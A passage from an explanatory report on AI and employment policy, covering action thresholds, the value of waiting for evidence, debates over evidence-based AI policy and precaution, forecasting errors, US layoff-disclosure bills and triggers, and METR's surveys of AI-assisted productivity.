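| Act now, with no way to recover the cost | 100 − 50 = +50 | −50 | +6.3 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 80 − 50 = +30 | 0 | +16.9 |
| Act now, and recover half the cost by cancelling if there is no effect | 100 − 50 = +50 | −25 | +17.2 |

Waiting is much better than acting irreversibly, even though the probability is above the threshold. If the official can cancel the policy and get half the money back, acting now is slightly better than waiting. Acting irreversibly now would also be slightly better than waiting if the delay allowed 40 of the 100 in losses to happen instead of 20, because the expected gain from waiting would fall to 5.6.

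A hiring subsidy that expires after two years is fairly easy to reverse, but a factory or an AI company that moves abroad because of a new tax may not come back. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers want policies to be adaptable but also to give businesses and workers enough certainty to invest and choose training. An employer may not create a two-year traineeship if the subsidy could end after one. Policies meant to be temporary can also become permanent, because the people who benefit campaign to keep them.

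The calculation also assumes that a year of data would give a clear answer, which is doubtful for most of the surveys economists have used. Suppose a study has a 20% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. The Norwegian study of workers aged 22 to 25 had about that 20% chance of detecting a decline of 6 log points. The chance of a null result is then 80% if the effect is real and 95% if it isn't, so a null result lowers the probability that the effect is real only from 0.56 to 0.52. If the study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a null result would lower that probability to 0.21, enough to rule out even the cheap policy.

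Information is worth collecting only if it could change the decision. Another year of the same household survey may not meet that test. Better options are the data on hours of AI use that Meng and Chen want, or the experiment with randomly assigned discounts that Chandar proposes.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting on thin evidence can lock in policies that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to harm. The dilemma is especially hard for jobs, because evidence will probably emerge gradually and the same uses of AI can both raise output and displace workers. The report, written by experts with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

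Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in 2024 that evidence of AI's risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They also called for incident reporting, monitoring and a plan for which policies to adopt under which conditions. A government could announce, for example, that a hiring subsidy will begin if two independent data sources show a gap above 10% for a year. People could agree on this rule even if they disagree about how likely such a gap is.

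Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demands for strong evidence can make evidence harder to get. They distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with AI from rules about how developers work, such as requirements to document and report. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is the first kind of rule and requiring nutrition labels is the second. They accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing bans, but consider it a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner. They list 15 measures that would produce information, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

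The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. A highly committal policy needs strong evidence because it is expensive or hard to reverse, while a reporting rule needs less because it is cheap and improves later decisions. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration requirement "practically negligible", which is plausible for one form but less so for all 15 measures together. They answer that the measures are still much less burdensome than a ban and that the largest developers have already promised to take many of the same steps.

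They also argue that the available evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what they can easily measure, and the technology industry funds or employs many of the researchers. In earlier disputes over tobacco, acid rain and climate change, industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues quote a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that a demand for proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Demanding proof sets the threshold close to 1 for every policy, however cheap the policy is and however large the possible loss.

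Those examples are all warnings that proved right, so they cannot show how often warnings prove right. A government that had redesigned its schools and benefits around the estimate that 47% of jobs were at high risk of automation would have prepared for losses that have not happened. It is also less clear which way the evidence on jobs is skewed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out that an executive would rather attribute a hiring freeze to AI than admit to having hired too many people during the pandemic. It also warns that researchers and journalists can easily imagine AI doing their own work, which may influence what they write about other people's jobs.

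### Economists for and against acting early

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". Sixteen of them had won a Nobel Prize, according to KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say we must act now on AI's economic impact* (2026). The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with large-scale job losses among the risks. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to understand these changes and to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society" (MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

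The signatories gave different reasons for urgency. In comments published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), the economist Ajay Agrawal said that society could not wait until the transformation was complete to redesign its political and economic systems. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, compared the situation to driving in fog and called for a coordinated effort to bring clarity. Agrawal's argument supports large reforms now, whereas Cunningham's mainly supports collecting better data.

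John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, ridiculed the idea that policymakers should act "before they have any idea what they're doing", according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and said that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the statement, argued that AI companies pursuing artificial general intelligence are in effect planning to displace people from meaningful work, and that AI therefore needs to be redirected towards tools that complement people.

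Cochrane's objection is mostly about C. If governments tend to choose badly, C includes the useful technology they might prevent, and the threshold is higher than the budget suggests. Acemoglu's objection is mostly about B, since the loss would include meaningful work as well as wages. Better estimates of the payroll gap would settle neither point. The statement also names no particular policy, so we can't estimate C or set a threshold.

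Other economists object to acting on the early correlations. *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) argues that the findings so far do not support claims of dramatic effects on employment, although lawmakers are already responding to them. Brookings calls claims of harm to particular groups of workers "premature". Both are judgements about what to believe, and they count against an expensive policy to replace lost jobs but not necessarily against a cheap one, such as requiring large companies to report layoffs linked to AI.

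### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle lowers the standard of evidence when the possible harm is severe. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, where governments agreed that if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental damage. This version is close to the action threshold because it still requires a measure to be worth its cost.

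Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the technology. The standard objection, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made in detail in the early 2000s, is that such a rule forbids every option, because precautions can also cause serious harm. Restricting AI to protect office jobs, for example, might delay a medical treatment or raise the price of legal advice. If the rule applied to restrictions as well as to AI, a government could not restrict AI and a company could not sell it, because neither could prove that its action was safe.

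Nassim Taleb and his co-authors tried to avoid this in 2014 by reserving the precautionary principle for threats of ruin, meaning irrecoverable harm on a global scale. A slump in hiring beginners could do lasting damage to the careers of people who graduate during it, but it is not ruin in this sense, so labour policy can rely on the ordinary comparison of costs and losses. Taleb's version is more relevant to decisions about AI safety, where some researchers fear irreversible catastrophes.

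If a disaster would cost 10,000 times as much as a precaution, any probability above 0.0001 justifies the precaution. But no existing study could distinguish a probability of 0.0001 from one of 0.00001, so the decision depends almost entirely on the probability the official assumed beforehand. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, think estimating the probability of such a risk is "not meaningful", because there are no past data to check the estimate against.

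An official who rejects a precaution for lack of evidence acts as if the probability were below the threshold, even without estimating it. Narayanan and Kapoor's point is still a reason to avoid relying on precise calculations and to favour precautions that would be useful anyway, such as better computer security. The probability is easier to estimate for jobs, because past recessions and earlier technologies give at least a rough idea of how often early signs of trouble turn into large losses.

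### Evidence that ages

A careful study can become a poor guide because AI has changed since the researchers collected their data. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by April, AI had reached three hours on METR's measure of the length of task AI can complete 80% of the time. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but a study of 2024 models clearly describes much weaker tools. METR's own estimate of how AI affects programmers went from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up within a year.

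An official can allow for age by giving old evidence less weight. Suppose the study in the earlier example used 2024 models, and there is an even chance that its result doesn't apply to 2026 models. If it doesn't apply, the official would expect the same result 40% of the time whether or not current models reduce hiring. Averaging the two cases gives a 50% chance of the result if the effect is real and a 30% chance if it isn't. The result is then about 1.7 times as likely if the effect is real as if it isn't, and the probability that the effect is real falls from 0.56 to 0.42, almost as large a drop as fragile specifications caused.

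Findings of no effect probably become outdated faster than findings of harm. If AI becomes more capable and people use it more, a finding of no effect in 2024 is weak evidence about 2026. A harm that had already appeared is more likely to have persisted, though it might fade as employers find new work for beginners. Findings about people and institutions stay relevant longer than findings about AI. For example, young workers depended on new vacancies in 2001 and still do, and outdated job codes can create a false decline regardless of what AI can do.

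According to Brookings, lasting economic effects will probably take years to show up in the data, and conclusions about current models could quickly become obsolete. By the time economists have solid evidence about one generation of AI, employers may be using another, so officials who want strong evidence about the latest models may never have it.

The errors in past forecasts are some guide to what future forecasts will be like. In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AI's long-term effects, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own.

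| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
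| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on employment and GDP | None by now (most forecasters) | None so far |

Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting political events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

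Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted unusually fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that its numerical measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Company leaders were also slightly too optimistic. Todd blames his own errors partly on hedging. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and a return to the slower one.

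The last row of the table matters most for labour policy. Most forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but they were right that it would not yet have large effects on employment. Their errors are a good reason to expect AI in two years to be more capable than most people predict, but a much weaker reason to think it more likely that AI is already destroying jobs, because AI's capabilities have grown faster than its effects on the economy.

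### When a trend should count for more than a level

A policy that takes two years to set up has to deal with the labour market of 2028, so the direction of a gap can matter more than its current size. The simple gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured among young workers grew from 15% to 19% in 11 months, and at that pace it would reach about 28% after another two years. If it stopped growing, it would still be 19%. Officials who can introduce a subsidy within a month don't need such a projection, because they could wait to see whether the gap keeps growing.

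Trends are also useful when researchers distrust the level. If a badly chosen comparison group makes every estimate 5 points too large, a gap measured as growing from 15 to 19 points really grew from 10 to 14, but the change is 4 points either way. This works only if the error stays constant. If restricting the payroll sample to surviving firms inflates growth in the less exposed jobs a little more each month, the measured gap will widen even if the true gap doesn't.

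To show a trend, the figures also have to measure the same thing each time, and the payroll study's three headline figures do not. A trend is no easier to measure than a level. The study's estimate of the gap between the top and bottom fifths of occupations, without controls, has a standard error of about 3.3 points. If two such estimates were independent, the difference between them would have a standard error of √2 × 3.3 = 4.7 points, which is more than the 4 points by which the gap widened. The real error is probably smaller, because the estimates share most of their firms and occupations.

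A trend is more convincing when the same people collected every figure in the same way, when it appears in another data source, and when there is a reason for it to continue. The payroll gap partly meets these conditions. AI use is still growing, so the gap may keep widening if AI is the cause. The household survey also shows a recent widening, but Meng and Chen found that it depends heavily on the weights. This evidence may justify preparing a hiring subsidy now and deciding later whether to pay for it, but it only weakly supports a permanent reform that depends on the gap reaching 28%.

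## How governments and companies use the early evidence

Two claims come up often in American debates about AI and jobs. One is the Stanford payroll study's finding that young workers' employment declined. The other is a 2025 warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. People repeating these claims have dropped some of the original qualifications.

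### The payroll study in the press and the Senate

In *'It's not going away'*, a Fortune article about the Stanford dashboard, Lichtenberg (2026) writes that AI is "eliminating the on-ramp" for beginners. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes the dashboard, says the dashboard measures a correlation between exposure to AI and employment, not a causal link. The article also says the data cover about one in six American workers. That is roughly the share whose employers use ADP, but the dashboard's sample had 4.6 million workers at 25,000 firms, about 3% of American workers.

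According to the article, Brynjolfsson had tested the finding against every major objection and the pattern held each time. His own words in the article are more careful: "Whatever it is, it's not going away." Two months later, his team published estimates in which controlling for education cut the gap by half or more.

A Senate hearing in July 2026 stayed closer to the evidence. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) quotes Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, who said the data on young workers in exposed jobs were "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs". She added that some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out. Her first point is a problem for legislators because many of their proposals count layoffs, and that count would miss an employer that stops hiring its usual 20 graduates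 a year but dismisses nobody.

### Amodei's warning

Amodei first gave the warning to Axios in May 2025. Print & Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses* quotes a later version from the TV programme 60 Minutes, in which he said AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He was forecasting what might happen without safeguards, not reporting a research finding.

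In November 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make employers report job losses linked to AI. Hawley said that "experts project" AI could drive unemployment up to 10–20% in five years. He did not name the experts, but the range is the same as Amodei's. ESG Dive, a business news site, then paraphrased Hawley as saying that AI is projected to drive unemployment up "by as much as 20%". With unemployment at 4%, a 20% increase would bring it only to 4.8%, far below the 10–20% Hawley cited.

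The payroll study offers little support for figures this large. Young people's employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% in 43 months, not by half. Unemployment was 4% in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Amodei's five-year forecast runs until 2030, so he could still be right.

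The warning's claims about entry-level office jobs and overall unemployment also need separate evidence. People aged 20 to 24 make up about 9% of the labour force. If half of them became unemployed, whatever their job, the national rate would rise by about 4.5 points, to 8.5%. Some entry-level office workers are older, but unemployment of 10–20% would probably require heavy job losses among experienced workers too, and the payroll data show little sign of those.

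### Employers who attribute layoffs to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). They had cited AI for 142,393 cuts so far that year, up from 54,694 by the same point in 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Total announced cuts for the year to date were down 41% from the same point in 2025 (Inland News Today, 2026, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*), so the share attributed to AI rose from about 5% to 21%.

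Counts of job cuts that employers attribute to AI are a poor measure of its effect on jobs. In November, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). AI's ability to replace workers can't have grown that much in a month. A few large announcements can dominate the count, and some describe plans that will take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to cut its product supply staff by 20 to 30% by 2030 through automation.

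American law requires large employers to give notice of mass layoffs. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers on its notice form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Employers who tick the box must name the technology. The National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none blamed AI or automation.

The contrast suggests that some employers may be lying, but it does not prove it. If each of 160 companies had a 5% chance of ticking the box, it would be very unlikely that none did. If the chance were 1%, none would tick it about one time in five. Challenger's 5% for 2025 is a share of jobs cut, not of companies, so the chance per company could be as low as 1% if a few large firms made most of the AI-related cuts.

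Incentives probably matter too, because executives who blame AI when they talk to investors have little to gain from telling a regulator the same. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

### Measurement and disclosure

Collecting data costs less than most labour policies, so it takes less evidence to justify. The table shows the status of the main American schemes in early December 2026, or at the latest date given.

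| Scheme | What it collects or would collect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford dashboard | Employment at ADP's clients by age and AI exposure | Running, with monthly updates |
| New York layoff notice | Whether automation contributed, and which technology | In use since March 2025 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Annual reports on AI from firms with more than 50 employees | Passed in June 2026; unsigned in late August |
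| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technology | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Notice of mass layoffs caused by AI, with quarterly state summaries | Signed in September 2026; starts in July 2027 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Hawley and Warner) | Quarterly reports from large companies and federal agencies | Introduced in November 2025; House version in June 2026; not law |
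| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | AI questions in federal surveys; disclosure of AI's role in mass layoffs | Introduced in December 2025; Senate hearing in July 2026; not law by August |

California's law keeps the existing size thresholds and penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, so small layoffs still go unreported. New York's act would reach further because it would apply even without a layoff. It would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce and business practices, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the House version of the Hawley-Warner bill, says that bill would also cover "hiring shifts", which are closer to what the payroll study found.

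All the disclosure schemes depend on employers knowing why they laid people off and reporting it honestly. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, which reviewed six federal bills, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. If a call centre lost a large client, cut 50 staff and gave a chatbot some of their work, one manager might report 50 AI-related layoffs and another might report none. Because employers could report the same layoffs so differently, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for standard definitions at the July hearing.

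A misleading count can do more harm than no count. If officials took New York's count of zero to mean that AI has had no effect, they might disregard better evidence of a hiring slowdown. It seems more useful to ask a business how it uses AI than why it dismissed people, because a manager can describe the business's use of AI without guessing what would have happened otherwise. Since 2023, the Census Bureau has asked businesses whether they use AI.

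### Support that helps whatever the cause

Unemployment insurance helps people who lose their jobs, whether they lose them because of AI, a recession or a bad manager. In October 2026, US Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats proposed a large expansion. Their bill, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would require states to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and replace at least 75% of a worker's earnings in their best recent quarter, up to a state maximum. Someone who earned $13,000 in that quarter would receive at least $750 a week if the maximum allowed it.

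The case for longer unemployment benefits depends little on evidence about AI. If the payroll decline turns out to have another cause, the money still reaches people without work, although it may lead some of them to search for longer. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues more generally for reducing the harm of losing a job "for any reason".

Unemployment insurance is a poor response to the payroll finding, though, because it mainly supports people who have already worked, and the gap comes from young people whom employers did not hire. The bill's separate jobseeker's allowance could help them if it covers people looking for a first job. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* adds that the system is meant to replace income temporarily, not to support workers through a permanent change in the economy.

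Another part of the bill does depend on why a worker lost a job. It would pay "transition wages" to workers displaced by AI while they retrain, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Someone would have to decide whether AI caused each job loss, and employers' statements are weak evidence. Paying anyone who loses a job in a shrinking occupation would avoid the need to identify the cause, but it would also help some people whom AI did not affect.

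By contrast, the Trump administration's Department of Labor proposed in November 2026 that people claiming unemployment insurance complete at least five job-search activities a week (*Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements*, 2026). The department wants consistent rules across states. But if the problem is a shortage of openings for beginners, more applications will mostly increase competition for the same jobs.

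### Taxes and limits on AI

Wyden has also drafted an excise tax on data centre operators. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax large technology companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net, according to supporters quoted by his office in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). These taxes would raise money from the industry rather than charge an employer for each worker it replaces, so supporters can defend them partly as fair or as a source of revenue, even if AI's effect on jobs is still uncertain.

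A tax meant to discourage automation needs much stronger evidence than exposure scores, which measure how much of an occupation's work could be automated and don't forecast job losses. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" in a staff report which estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. That estimate is in effect an exposure score, because his staff based it on asking ChatGPT to judge how far each occupation's tasks could be automated.

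If interest rates or remote work caused the decline in young workers' employment, a robot tax or a limit on deploying AI would not bring their jobs back, and it would make useful software more expensive. If AI is the cause and the government does nothing, several years of graduates may start their careers late or in worse jobs. Even if AI does harm beginners, a tax may not be the best remedy, because a hiring subsidy might help them without slowing the technology.

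### Policies that start automatically

A government can avoid deciding now by passing a law that takes effect when an indicator reaches a set level. Wyden's bill, for example, would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks, rather than the usual maximum of 26, when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

Since 2000, national unemployment has reached that threshold only after the 2008 financial crisis and for a few months in 2020. The rule would rarely cause a false alarm, but it would miss job losses confined to beginners. By Atkinson and Yamco's figures, the loss they found among workers aged 20 to 24 would raise the national rate by only about 0.08 percentage points.

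A more sensitive trigger produces more false alarms. Suppose the true gap between exposed and other jobs is zero, each monthly estimate has a standard error of 3 points, and a subsidy starts at a gap of 5 points. Chance alone would start it in about 5% of months. If the monthly errors were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year would be

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46.

Averaging over 12 months removes much of the noise but adds a delay. If a real gap of 12 points opened overnight, the average would take ten months to reach 10. Even well-tested triggers can give false alarms. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments to households when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. That signal had accompanied every American recession since 1970, but it also appeared in mid-2024, and no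 recession followed.

The choice of indicator can even reverse the conclusion. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports these changes in employment for women aged 22 to 25.

| Occupations | Yearly average since November 2022 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Least exposed fifth | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Gap | 5.8 points | 1.8 points |

A trigger based on employment in exposed jobs would show that conditions had worsened. One based on the gap between exposed jobs and the comparison group would show a large improvement, because the comparison group had started to shrink too. The right choice depends on the policy, since the gap is a better measure of AI's role, but the decline in exposed jobs better indicates whether these women need help.

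Revisions also cause trouble. A subsidy set to start when the Stanford study's adjusted decline reached 10 log points would have started in August 2025, when the estimate was 11.7. A year later, the revised estimate was 5.3. The dashboard also replaces its sample of firms every month as its five-year window moves forward, and the lab plans to expand and reweight it. These changes are sensible for research, but a law would need a fixed definition, and preferably data that a private company can't withdraw.

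Official data are steadier but can still conflict. Forecasters expected employers to add 90,000 jobs in November 2026. Employers cut 6,000 instead, yet unemployment fell. The two figures come from different surveys, and the margin of error on the monthly change in jobs is more than 100,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revises its job count as more employers reply, but it revises the unemployment rate much less.

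### Programmers' output as a safety signal

METR measures programmers' output partly because programmers and researchers build AI. If AI makes them much more productive, new systems could arrive sooner, leaving companies and governments less time to test them and prepare safeguards. Labour economists want to know whether employers need fewer programmers, but for AI safety it matters more whether those programmers are improving AI faster.

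In its 2026 survey, METR asked about the value of people's work as well as its speed. One of its examples is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of data that would otherwise have taken too long to be worthwhile. If the researcher spends eight hours on an experiment and two on a display that would have taken 16 hours without AI, they do 24 hours of work in ten, or 2.4 times the speed. But if the display is worth only as much as three hours on the experiment, the day's work is worth 11 hours on the experiment. Without AI, the researcher could have spent all ten hours on the experiment, so the value has risen only 1.1 times.

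AI companies already use surveys like this, but some have been very small. METR notes that Anthropic's safety documents for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 used surveys of fewer than 20 people, while the document for Mythos used a survey of 130. If half of 20 randomly chosen employees said AI had doubled their output, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all staff who would say the same would run from about 28% to 72%. METR recommends larger samples, questions about value, and asking managers or productivity researchers as well as the people doing the work.

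METR's own survey was larger but not representative, since only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's first trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. The two groups did different work, but the difference in results is another reason to suspect that people overestimate AI's benefit. METR's later trial probably understated it. A company that relied on only one of these methods could overestimate or underestimate the benefit.

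If an estimate is too low, a company could build more capable systems before its safeguards are ready, which may be hard to undo. Overestimating could lead it to delay a useful product or divert safety staff from a more urgent problem, and repeated false alarms would make later warnings easier to ignore. When underestimating could do much more harm, a company has good reason to act on weaker evidence than a journal would accept, at least by testing more often and tightening security.

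### Who holds the data

Much of the most timely evidence comes from companies with a stake in how people read it. ADP holds the payroll records, Anthropic and Microsoft hold the chat logs behind widely used scores of jobs' exposure to AI, and Challenger sells services to employers that are cutting staff. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, uses its customers' spending to track how many businesses pay for AI. Outsiders can usually get summaries, but not the records they would need to check how a company chose its sample or classified its data.

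The most valuable data that researchers lack would connect an employer's use of AI to its later hiring. AI developers know which businesses are their customers, and payroll companies know whom those businesses employ, but outside researchers can rarely combine the two. The PREPARE Act would encourage companies to share data on AI adoption voluntarily, so those with something to hide could stay out. At the July hearing, Palagashvili proposed linking government surveys of businesses to data on their actual hiring and wages, and adding occupations to the wage records that employers already file. Roll Call reports that she also wanted a timely count of people starting to work for themselves, who don't appear in payroll data. With linked data, economists could compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, without relying on an exposure score or a manager's explanation. The comparison would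 not establish cause, because firms would still choose whether to adopt AI.
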